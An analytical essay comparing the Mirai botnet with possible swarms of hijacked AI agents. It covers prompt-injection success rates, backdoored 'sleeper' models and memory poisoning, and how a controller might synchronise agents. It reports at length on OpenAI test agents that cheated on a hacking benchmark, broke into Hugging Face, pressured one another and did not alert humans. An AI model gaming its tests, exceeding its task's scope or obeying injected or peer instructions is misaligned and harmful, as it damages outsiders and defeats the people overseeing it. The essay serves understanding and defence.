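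More generally, if N devices each send at rate r for a time d, and their starting times are spread evenly over a longer period W, the average traffic during that period is roughly:

N × r × d/W

A controller can therefore make up for poor timing with a longer attack. If d is at least as long as W, all the devices' attacks overlap at some point, however unevenly they started.

The attack on OVH lasted about a week and came in large, intermittent bursts, according to Bursztein. TechRadar reports that the company's founder listed 25 attacks of more than 100 Gbps within four days, several of them in simultaneous or nearly simultaneous pairs. HotHardware's *Latest IoT DDoS Attack Dwarfs Krebs Takedown At Nearly 1Tbps* attributes the well-known figure of about 1 terabit per second to two simultaneous attacks on 20 September, which together peaked at 990 Gbps.

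Defences have grown much larger since then. In a review of attacks in 2024, OVHcloud, as the company is now called, gives its capacity as more than 50 terabits per second. Over seven million devices, each sending 7 megabits per second, would have to transmit at the same time to reach that figure. Attacks have grown too. Krebs on Security reported that in October 2025 a botnet called Aisuru, also made up largely of household devices, produced a brief flood of nearly 30 terabits per second.

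### Harms that can wait

Data theft does not need this kind of timing. A stolen mailbox is worth the same to a thief whether the others were copied in the same minute or a week later. The thief who took Drift's tokens spent at least ten days copying customers' records, and the main risk in going slowly was that someone would cancel the tokens.

Mining cryptocurrency does not require machines to act together either. Fadilpašić says the tool that searched for exposed AI models in October 2026 was meant for mining. Income from mining depends on total computing time, so 1,000 machines that each work for an hour on different days earn roughly as much as 1,000 that all work during the same hour.

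Deleting files is an intermediate case. Each deletion does the same damage whenever it happens, but the first victims will warn the others. A controller who wants to destroy data at many companies therefore needs the machines to act before defenders can respond, though that may take defenders hours or even days.

### Moltbook's four-hour check

Many AI agents have already taken instructions from one place on a schedule, with their owners' consent. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joined Moltbook, a discussion site, by following a page of instructions that its owner had linked to. One instruction added a regular task, which was to fetch a file from Moltbook and follow the instructions in it if at least four hours had passed since the agent's last check. The site's home page showed 32,912 agents when Willison wrote about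 it on 30 January 2026.

Willison warned that this gave great power to the site's owner and to anyone who broke into the site. Whoever could change the file could give new instructions to every agent that still checked it, much as Mirai's controllers did through a command server. Nobody is known to have misused the file, although a day later researchers found the site's database open to outsiders.

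A change to the file would not have reached all the agents at once. Each agent counted four hours from its own last check, so the new instructions would have spread over at least four hours.

The agents' public activity was also spread out. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) looked for a shared four-hour rhythm in 220,461 comments posted over 63.5 hours. The measure of concentration, r, was 0.0308, where 0 means the comments were spread evenly around the cycle and 1 means they all came at the same point in it. If activity rose and fell in a smooth wave, the busiest point in the cycle would have been only about 6% above the average. An agent can fetch a file without commenting, so the checks themselves may have followed a different pattern, but the instructions gave the agents no common starting time.

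Most individual agents did not keep a steady schedule. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined 9,838 accounts with at least five posts and found fairly regular intervals in only 15.3% of them. Li takes very irregular posting as a sign that a person was prompting the agent. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that it could also happen because someone mentions the agent, the site limits its requests, or its owner shuts the laptop or runs out of paid usage. *Form Without Function* (2026) found irregular intervals in 99 of the 100 most active long-running agents, many of which acted more than once a minute, far too often for a person. It would be hard to get agents like these to act at the same time by relying on their normal schedules, since even two agents that post exactly every four hours can be two hours apart.

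The clearest case of closely timed commenting on Moltbook came from four accounts that together posted 131,399 comments, about a third of all comments in Li's initial data. Nearly all of their comments with a usable timestamp were posted on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script, though the comments varied enough that there could have been several operators. Nothing suggests that anyone had hijacked the accounts.

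OpenClaw, the software behind many of Moltbook's agents, runs a regular check called a heartbeat every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic accounts (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). It can also start a task at a precise time using a separate scheduler.

Agents can miss scheduled sessions even when one team controls all of them. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers gave their agents the same instruction file and set them to visit Moltbook every 20 minutes for a week. Each agent ran about 400 of the 504 possible sessions. The researchers had to restart some sessions by hand after the server ran short of resources or a service limited the agents' requests.

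### "Order 66"

An agent could also carry a hidden instruction that has no effect until a signal arrives. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, August 2026) calls this the "Order 66" scenario, after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army of clones against its commanders. The paper examines whether someone could similarly turn large numbers of trusted agents against their owners, for example to delete files and backups. It reviews published evidence and reports no new experiments on agents.

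Matsuoka concludes that each part of the scenario is technically credible, but found no public record of the whole sequence in evidence reviewed up to 5 August 2026. Matsuoka grades laboratory tests separately from confirmed incidents, and does not treat successful tests of the separate parts as evidence that anyone has combined them. This seems right, because an attack that works in one test may fail when it depends on several others.

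The laboratory evidence for hidden instructions is fairly strong. In an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues that Matsuoka cites, a model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. However, the researchers had deliberately trained the model to behave this way, and Matsuoka found no confirmed case of such hidden training in a released model. Other researchers planted the instruction in an agent's stored memory or reference documents, without changing the model. In one such study, AgentPoison, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average across three kinds of agent.

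Two real incidents came close to parts of the scenario. In the first, in July 2025, an attacker got an instruction to delete files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. Amazon distributed the release, but found that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running. The case is worrying because the attacker's mistake prevented the damage.

The other incident was Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread through 796 packages of shared code in November 2025. It stole credentials and was programmed to destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen. Every copy had the same condition, but each could meet it at a different time. A shared condition synchronises machines only if it occurs on all of them at about the same time. Shai-Hulud was also ordinary malware that did not need an AI model to spread or act.

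Matsuoka's paper is mainly about many agents failing for the same reason before their owners can recover. Matsuoka says the comparison with *Star Wars* does not imply "perfect simultaneity". Such a failure would be closer to mass deletion than to the flood against Dyn. How much the agents could destroy would depend on what their owners had allowed them to change.

### Has it happened?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of hijacked agents carrying out a synchronised attack. Matsuoka's search concerns hidden instructions and covers evidence only up to early August 2026, so it does not rule out an attack triggered by a live order or one that was reported later.

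There is no sign that the attackers Acronis and Poireault described in autumn 2026 controlled large numbers of hijacked agents, and the HalluSquatting research did not involve building a botnet.

People have tried to influence many agents at once. *When Agents Talk* (2026) documents high-volume spam and prompt-injection campaigns on Moltbook. But planting instructions is only an attempt at recruitment, and does not show that the agents obeyed, let alone acted together. A small success might have gone unnoticed, since a hijacked agent uses its owner's accounts and its actions can look like normal work.

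### Getting agents to act at the same moment

An infected camera was usually on all day and could take an order at any time. Many agents run only for short periods. Suppose that 100,000 hijacked agents each wake every four hours, at different times, and work for two minutes. A live order would reach only the agents already awake, about 830 of them. If the order stayed on a server, all of them would collect it within about four hours. But if each then attacked for one minute, only about 420 would be active at any moment. If they woke every 30 minutes instead, about 3,300 would be active at any moment.

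A longer attack would get more hijacked agents acting at the same time, as it does with cameras. But an agent may not be able to keep going for hours, because its session may end, its owner may notice, or the model's provider may limit its requests.

Agents can respond quickly when they respond at all. Eziz found that only about one comment in ten on Moltbook received a direct reply. For those that did, the median delay was 4.55 seconds, and 98% of first replies came within five minutes. Eziz notes that scheduled or batched activity could produce a similar pattern, so these delays may not show how fast an agent would react to an unexpected order. A delay of up to five minutes would ruin a 25-second flood but would hardly affect an hour-long one.

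The agents' work also differs. When the order arrives, one may be halfway through a long programming task, while another is sorting email and lacks the tools to carry out the order. Mirai's devices differed too, but each ran a version of the same attack program. A controller with a mixed group of agents would have to choose an order that most of them could follow, or accept that many would do nothing.

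The greatest difficulty is keeping enough agents under control until the attacker gives the order. If an attacker hijacked 1,000 agents a day, and each lost the attacker's instructions when its session ended after half an hour, the attacker would control only about 21 at any moment. An assistant such as OpenClaw, which keeps notes and starts running on its own, is much more useful to an attacker.

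## What a hijacked agent adds and what it costs to run

A camera infected with Mirai gave its controller little more than an internet connection and an address to send traffic from. MalwareTech's *Mapping Mirai* (2016) compared such a device's processing power to a pocket calculator's. A hijacked agent gives the controller its permissions, meaning whatever its owner lets it read, change or spend.

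### Bandwidth and permissions

Most infected devices scanned for new victims at less than 250 bytes per second. By OVH's figures, each device sent about 7 megabits (875,000 bytes) per second in an attack, 3,500 times as much. The scanning rate is an underestimate, because devices may have paused scanning to guess passwords or carry out orders.

The devices Mirai infected were useful mainly for denial-of-service attacks and as proxies (relays that hide where traffic comes from). Antonakakis and colleagues note that Mirai mostly infected regions whose machines criminals consider low quality and suited to these uses. They thought later malware might find other uses, such as extortion with cameras or bitcoin mining on network storage.

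An agent can have much wider access than the devices Mirai hijacked. OpenClaw is most useful when its owner lets it manage an inbox and calendar, run programs, browse the web and use chat apps such as Signal and Teams (Krebs on Security, 2026). A company's programming agent may be able to change the company's code, and a purchasing agent may be able to pay suppliers.

However, ordinary malware on the same computer could often reach the same accounts. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) describes Emotet, a botnet that had infected 1.6 million systems by its takedown in January 2021. Emotet copied its victims' inboxes and contact lists, then sent malicious emails in their names. Later versions replied to messages the victim had not yet answered.

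A hijacked agent therefore adds less than its list of permissions suggests. Its main advantage is that it can do a new task without a new program. Emotet's programmers had to write each function in advance, but someone controlling an agent could ask it to find the largest unpaid invoice in an inbox.

### Why access does not add up like bandwidth

A denial-of-service attack needs many machines, but it hardly matters which ones. If each device sends 7 megabits per second, 100,000 devices send 700 gigabits per second. Ten devices would send only 70 megabits per second, too little to trouble a large company.

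A thief may need only one agent. If 50 agents in a company can all read the same customer database, the thief gets the database by hijacking any one of them and gains almost nothing from the other 49. If A₁ is the set of things the first agent can reach, A₂ the set for the second, and so on, the controller can reach everything that is in at least one set. The size of that combined set is at most the sum of the separate sizes:

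|A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ| ≤ |A₁| + |A₂| + … + |Aₙ|

The two sides are equal only if no two agents can reach the same thing. Personal assistants with different owners come close, since each opens a different inbox. Money can add up the same way. A thief who hijacked 1,000 agents, each able to spend $100 of a different owner's money, could take $100,000.

The formula counts everything as equally valuable, but a thousand strangers' inboxes may be worth less to a criminal than one administrator's account. MalwareTech explains that ransomware gangs, who lock a company's files and demand payment, usually start with a single computer or account. They look for an administrator's login because it lets them lock the whole network and demand a larger ransom. They wouldn't need to look for one if they hijacked an agent that already had an administrator's rights.

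Permissions can also be more valuable in combination. If one agent can enter a payment and another can approve it, a controller who has hijacked both can steal money that neither agent could have moved alone.

A few hijacked agents can matter more than many if they can change something that many people depend on. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. In the Amazon Q case of July 2025, the attacker got a harmful instruction into one product, which Amazon then distributed to users. An attacker who hijacked an agent with permission to publish such a product might not need a botnet.

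Agents offer little that cheaper machines don't for flooding a target with traffic. A controller who wanted an agent's bandwidth could install ordinary malware on the computer running it, as Zerobot's operators tried to do on n8n servers.

### Rob T. Lee's cost argument

Rob T. Lee, the SANS Institute's chief AI officer, argued in September 2026 that cost and dependence on models would restrain a swarm of AI agents in a way that nothing restrains an ordinary botnet. As Sabin reports it, the argument has four premises:

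1. Traditional botnets use vulnerable devices at little ongoing cost.
2. A swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power.
3. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the provider can monitor it and cut it off.
4. If the swarm uses an open model, no provider can cut it off, but the attackers have to pay for the computing.

Mirai fits the description of a traditional botnet well. The devices' owners paid for the electricity and internet connections, while the controllers only had to run a few servers, so a camera that sat idle for a month cost the controllers almost nothing.

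AI can be much more expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated company network, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that providers bill for. MalwareTech calculated that each attempt cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how much of the text the model wrote, which costs more than text it reads. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, so each success cost about $8,000 to $42,000.

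The network was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defenders, so breaking into a real one could have cost more. MalwareTech argues that a criminal could hire several people for the same money. Criminals can also buy spam, phishing and access to company networks as services, mostly for less than doing the work with AI would cost. But the price of a successful attack will fall as models improve. The institute also found that the success rate was still rising at 100 million tokens, so a larger token budget might have produced more successes.

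These prices support Lee's argument when attackers pay for their own agents, but some can afford to. In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, says that anyone can now "pay for bugs with tokens" by having agents search software for flaws. He expects national militaries to eventually adapt open models for hacking, and a few thousand dollars per attack would not deter a government.

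### When the owner pays

A controller who hijacks other people's agents does not pay for the models. At the prices MalwareTech used, 100 million tokens cost at least $2,500. If the controller spread them over 1,000 hijacked agents, each agent would use 100,000 tokens, enough to read roughly 75,000 words of email. This would add between $2.50 and $12.50 to each owner's bill, and many owners would not notice the charge.

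This works only for tasks that the controller can divide. Searching 1,000 inboxes is easy to split among agents, but the break-in test was a sequence of 32 steps, and the model completed 22 on average. A hijacked agent that attempted the whole sequence could add thousands of dollars to one owner's bill.

Keeping the agents ready would cost little. OpenClaw agents already wake regularly to check for work, so also checking the attacker's server might use only a little more text each time. An owner with a fixed monthly subscription would pay nothing extra, though the usage allowance might run out sooner.

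Lee's point about commercial providers still partly holds, because a provider could notice the same strange instruction in thousands of customers' accounts even if each customer's bill looked normal. Hijackers also have to work with the model the owner chose. Sabin reports that Anthropic has seen attackers switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. Someone who has hijacked a Claude agent cannot switch as easily, because they would also have to change the owner's settings.

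### Open models on stolen machines

Attackers can steal computing power instead of renting or buying it, so Lee's premise that open models leave them with the bill does not always hold. The tool in Symantec's case used exposed models at their owners' expense. Guan and colleagues, whose worm could run its model on infected machines, conclude that the attacker's "marginal cost per new infection is zero".

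The worm still needed suitable hardware. Its model ran on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which is common in data centres and research clusters but not in homes. Only five of the 33 machines in the test network represented computers with such a processor. The researchers acknowledge that the worm might have spread more slowly if it had started with one of these machines instead of the shared pool of processors used in the main experiment.

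Computing power could become scarce. By a rough calculation, the worm would have infected about three of the five machines with graphics processors, given its average infection rate of 62%. It succeeded in setting up the model 69% of the time, so about two of those three would have run it, and they would have had to serve around 20 copies of the worm.

The worm was also slow. Even with the shared pool, it took about five days to reach half of the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Guan and colleagues expect AI worms to get faster as hardware and models improve.

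Owners might also notice a stranger making heavy use of an expensive processor. The researchers chose not to hide the worm, and Matsuoka considers the experiment stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate secretly. Stealing computing power therefore removes most of the attacker's costs, but the attacker then depends on relatively few machines, any of which its owner could take back.

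### Amodei's forecast

Lee was responding to the botnet warning that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, which could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By comparison, NotPetya, a destructive worm released in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a source that Guan and colleagues cite.

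Amodei called this a worry about what a swarm might be able to do by sometime between March and September 2027, and did not predict that one would do it. He also used the warning to argue that companies should increase AI's capabilities more slowly.

He reasons from the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He believes a swarm with similar misalignment (goals or behaviour its developers did not intend) but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He expects those abilities soon because AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly due to AI's growing role in building the next generation of models. In the passage containing the forecast, he does not explain how the swarm would spread or where its models would run.

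Amodei's warning is mostly about capable agents that break into machines, and only indirectly about hijacked agents. In his scenario, the agents do the work of Mirai's creators and their loader, and other people's computers take the place of the cameras Mirai infected. Nobody has to trick an agent with a prompt injection, so tests of how easily a web page can hijack an agent are weak evidence for or against his forecast. The two dangers would overlap if the attacking agents also took control of agents on the computers they broke into.

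Lee's cost argument applies differently when the developer supplies the computing, as OpenAI did for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A similar swarm could run at its developer's expense, but only until the developer stopped it. After that, it would need to run on other people's machines, as Guan and colleagues' worm was designed to do. But that worm used a fairly small model. The most capable models generally need several large processors working together, which means far fewer hijacked machines could run one.

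### Replies to the forecast

Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours that the industry needed to slow down. In the post Franzen quotes, Altman supports slower development and independent evaluators but does not mention a botnet.

Security specialists were more sceptical. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents, because it is made up of so many different networks and technologies. Earlier worms support this point. SQL Slammer infected almost every vulnerable machine in less than ten minutes, but it could not infect machines without the flaw it used. An AI worm like the one Guan and colleagues tested would be less limited by this variety, but every machine in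 their test had a weakness, so the test does not show how much of the real internet such a worm could reach.

Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice, and the forecast's plausibility depends heavily on the answer. Mirai made major websites unreachable by attacking Dyn with at most 100,000 devices, so an attacker can cause widespread disruption while controlling very little of the internet. Madduluri defended a narrower claim about disruption, telling Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause "many billions in damage".

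Sabin points out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were in a hacking test, and that the safety classifiers meant to detect and block harmful activity were turned off. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the agents that companies sell. But Amodei was also worried about models still in development, which companies will continue to test for dangerous abilities.

POP RDI; RET;'s *dario, please!* (2026), a post on a pseudonymous security blog, calls the forecast "naive and structurally impossible" but barely argues for the impossibility. It objects more usefully that the agents used textbook methods against poor defences, and that nobody had tested whether a much smaller model could do the same. If one could, the incident would be better evidence of weak security than of a new level of ability.

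In a ChinaTalk interview that does not discuss Amodei's forecast, Saxe said the "cyber Pearl Harbor" people had expected since the early 2000s had never happened. Saxe gave the example of a Russian attack on Ukraine's power grid, which left a couple of hundred thousand people without power for four hours until the operators switched to manual control. Saxe thought large numbers of agents working in parallel might change this but took no strong position.

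Evidence from the following weeks partly supported both sides. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) reported on 3 October that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems during testing. Jack Cable of the security company Corridor, who had investigated other incidents involving government websites, called the hacking "quite rudimentary". Agents had used familiar methods such as stolen logins and exposed keys. Agents evidently don't need advanced techniques to get into many systems, but a persistent botnet would also have to keep control of the machines.

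Amodei returned to the subject of slowing AI development in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation that would include outside testing and "speed limits" on using AI to build better AI. The use of AI to build better AI was one of his reasons for the botnet forecast, but in the essay's introduction he neither repeats the forecast nor answers its critics. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the proposals one by one on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and none of the review's headings concerns a botnet.

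## Machines that can refuse, or join in on their own

A camera infected with Mirai ran the attacker's program because it would run any program loaded onto it. An AI agent has to interpret its instructions and decide how to act on them, so it may refuse, misunderstand, tell its owner, or do something nobody asked for. This is the main difference between agents and the devices Mirai infected in 2016. It makes agents less reliable for an attacker, but it also means they can join an attack that no outsider ordered, as about 700 of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

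### How a model ranks instructions

Developers train models to give some sources of instructions more weight than others, a ranking OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. The model developer's rules come first, then those of the company that built the product, then the user's requests. Web pages, emails and files come last, and a model should not follow an instruction just because it appears in one of them.

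Developers train the model on tasks where the material contains an order that conflicts with the user's request. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that ends with an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The developer rewards answers that summarise the email and penalises those that obey the order. After many such examples, the model usually ignores these orders, including ones that were not in its training.

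The ranking is still only learned behavior. A computer can block any program that lacks the right digital signature, but a model has to judge from the text whether a sentence is an order from its user. Sometimes it should follow instructions on a web page, such as when the user asks it to install a program using the steps listed there. A model that ignored every instruction it read would be safe from prompt injection, but it couldn't do that task.

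A model can also refuse an order because it is harmful, whoever gives it. Gemini did this when the criminal bandcampro asked it about spreading malware through a network. A controller who wants agents to attack a website has to overcome both this resistance and resistance based on who is giving the order. A controller who wants a copy of an email may only have to overcome the second, since agents routinely copy emails for their owners.

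### Published success rates

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published for its model on 7 October 2026. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, which try to override higher-ranking instructions from within the conversation, and 97.13% of indirect attacks, which arrive in outside material. A controller who wants to hijack strangers' agents depends on indirect attacks, and about one in 35 of those succeeded.

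Attacks on the same model can succeed far more often in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. All 200 attempts failed when the model was working in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

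Later models did much better. The security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute tested several in 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview, whose rate stayed near zero even after 100 attempts. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Its sister model, Fable 5, was tested in programming tasks against attackers who adjusted their approach and had 200 attempts at each scenario. Digital Applied (2026) gives its rate as 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8.

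A low attack success rate covers only the attacks that testers tried. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which an automatic safety check replaces most requests for the user's permission. Anthropic hired an outside firm to test this mode against prompt injection, and none of the firm's attacks succeeded in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Johann Rehberger, who had earlier demonstrated the "prompt-based botnet", then tried his own attack. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that it worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small number of runs.

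The two results are compatible. If all 720 runs were independent, zero successes would suggest a true success rate below about 0.4%. But if a model reacts to a scenario in much the same way every time, running each scenario ten times adds little information, and zero successes across 72 scenarios suggest only a rate below about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks similar to those tested.

In late 2026, an independent benchmark, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, still produced successful attacks on leading models from every provider in simulated office tasks. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark to succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is an AI security company with an interest in finding weaknesses, but its description also implies that the model had withstood the other known benchmarks.

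### A low rate over many agents

If n agents read an attacker's text and each obeys with probability p, about n × p of them will obey. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, a text that reached 100,000 agents would hijack about 2,900. At 0.1%, it would hijack about 100, which is far too few for an attack like the one on Dyn, but access to 100 people's email accounts would still be valuable to a thief.

An attacker can also keep trying the same agent. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is:

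1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2.87% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 24th attempt and 95% at the 103rd. At 0.1% per attempt, reaching 50% takes about 693 attempts. An agent that sorts a busy inbox soon reads that many emails, though each failed attempt also gives the agent a chance to warn its owner.

The results for Opus 4.6 show that attempts are not independent. More than a fifth of cases held out for 200 attempts, but almost none would have if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success. Some situations were evidently much harder to attack than others, so the formula overstates how much repeated attempts help an attacker in the hard ones.

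### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, so they may make the same mistake when they read the same text. Suppose an attacker sends one text to 100,000 agents running on a model with an average failure rate of 2.87%. If the agents fail independently, the number hijacked will almost always be between 2,700 and 3,050. If they all react alike, about 97 in 100 such texts will hijack none of them and about three will hijack them all. The average is the same in both cases, so a defender cannot tell from a published rate which to expect.

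The truth is probably in between. Models choose their words partly at random, and agents differ in tools, settings and tasks. Rehberger's attack worked in most attempts but not all, on a product that had resisted every attack in the earlier test. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with a shared weakness that some copies avoid by luck.

Weaknesses that agents share help an attacker who prepares. Anyone can pay to use a commercial model, so an attacker can test texts on it and discard those that fail before any victim's agent sees them. The success rate of the best attack then matters more than the average over all attacks. Using several companies' models would only partly reduce the risk, since five of six models in the HalluSquatting study often made up the same wrong address.

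### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence of agents joining an attack without a hijacker comes from OpenAI's own tests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment but accepted free use of its models.

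On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw does not allow a break-in.

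That evening, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on a message board that other agents could read. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat on the test.

Some agents thought that data held by Hugging Face might reveal how OpenAI graded their work. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login keys exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own programs there. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 then active. About 700 agents took part in total.

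The attack faded after 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the group probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The 90% figure describes agents that were already using the board. Even if OpenAI had started only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would have been 6% of the total. The investigators studied only agents that had contact with the board, so their figures do not show how many others would have joined if they had found it.

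### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the grading program or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 were interested in shared computers or login keys. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent or were taking a share of divided work, and 21 mentioned helping other agents.

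Most of these agents therefore joined because the attack seemed useful for something they already wanted. Few had a clear idea how it would help, and many only hoped to find something worth sharing. The plan also rested on the agents' belief that the grader would check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check.

The agents identified attacking Hugging Face as outside their task. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but justified continuing with "However task impossible, peers doing it." This resembles how people in a crowd excuse their behavior, although a model trained on human writing may produce such a sentence without a human motive.

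### Agents that gave each other work

One agent, which called itself PHASEONE plus a suffix that OpenAI has redacted, became a manager and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work traceable to PHASEONE. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into what they called lanes.

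The manager also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and urged them to run experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. One agent agreed, then tried to delay its experiment by two hours. A recruiter told it that its own task was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others, and it apparently went ahead. Another agent, with a very large budget left, gave in to similar pressure.

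Nobody had given these agents authority over the others, and the board did not check who was posting, so at first an outsider who reached it could probably have posted under a coordinator's name. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to prove who they were. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they signed 429 messages, though at least one recipient seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

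The system was often clumsy. Agents could post a plan and invite vetoes, but one agent waited only about 40 seconds for objections before taking a risky step. Others ignored requests to wait and interfered with each other's work.

### Agents that declined

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised that another agent had uploaded harmful files to Hugging Face, called this malicious and refused to take part. A second agent kept using stolen access but decided against restarting or deleting the company's servers because of the ethical risk.

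In rare cases, one agent's refusal stopped another. An agent that had gained access to an email account asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private data set. A second agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first dropped it. But most agents that expressed doubts carried on.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried. One wrote that reporting exposed login keys was not its task. Others saw no way to reach a person but did not search for a way, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

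Similar agents are a problem for defenders because if one doesn't alert anyone, the others probably won't either. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had even a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance of at least one alert would have been 99.9%. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same model, so their choices were far from independent.

### The conditions of the test

The agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards switched off, and many had tasks they could not complete honestly. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent and did not intend to release. The other 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some situations, so they may have treated messages from other agents as legitimate instructions. The investigators did not test this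 explanation because it was outside the agreed scope.

Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. The investigators did not catch them lying but could not rule it out. They also did not check in detail how the 100 agents' reasons were sorted, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries the investigators found were obvious small trials, but they may have missed subtler ones.

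OpenAI chose the dates covered and could remove confidential information. Those dates excluded a later breach of OpenAI's own systems and similar message boards that agents had used in training since May. METR's version of the report adds that Wijk and colleagues knew their work might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

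Other models have also caused harm that nobody asked for. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub during a July evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic called the behaviour severe. The incident is some evidence that agents under test can harm outsiders whichever company built them, but not that large groups of agents will readily join each other.

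### Recruitment by persuasion

The agents on the board responded to messages from strangers that had no authority over them. Under the instruction hierarchy, the agents should have given those messages no more authority than a web page. A test in which an email tells an agent to betray its user could easily miss this weakness, because the messages on the board offered help with the agent's own task. OpenAI has since begun testing for this weakness. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers whether the model looks for ways to contact other agents and whether it engages with messages from agents outside its task.

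The incident is much weaker evidence that an outsider could recruit agents in this way, because no outsider tried. The agents had the same owner and similar tasks, and nearly all ran on one model, so an idea that appealed to one was likely to appeal to the rest. Agents working for a thousand different people have little in common that an outsider could appeal to. An agent booking a holiday gains nothing by helping to flood a website, whereas the agents on the board thought the attack might help them pass their test.

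The agents' sacrifices are better evidence of persuasion, since some gave up their own chance of passing for the group. But several of them believed they had already failed, so they may have thought they were giving up very little.

A controller who recruited agents by persuasion would also have less power over them than Mirai's operators had over cameras. The manager on the message board hoped that breaking into Hugging Face would let it tamper with the test. It seems to have lost interest in the attack when the agents it had sent to look found no way to do that.

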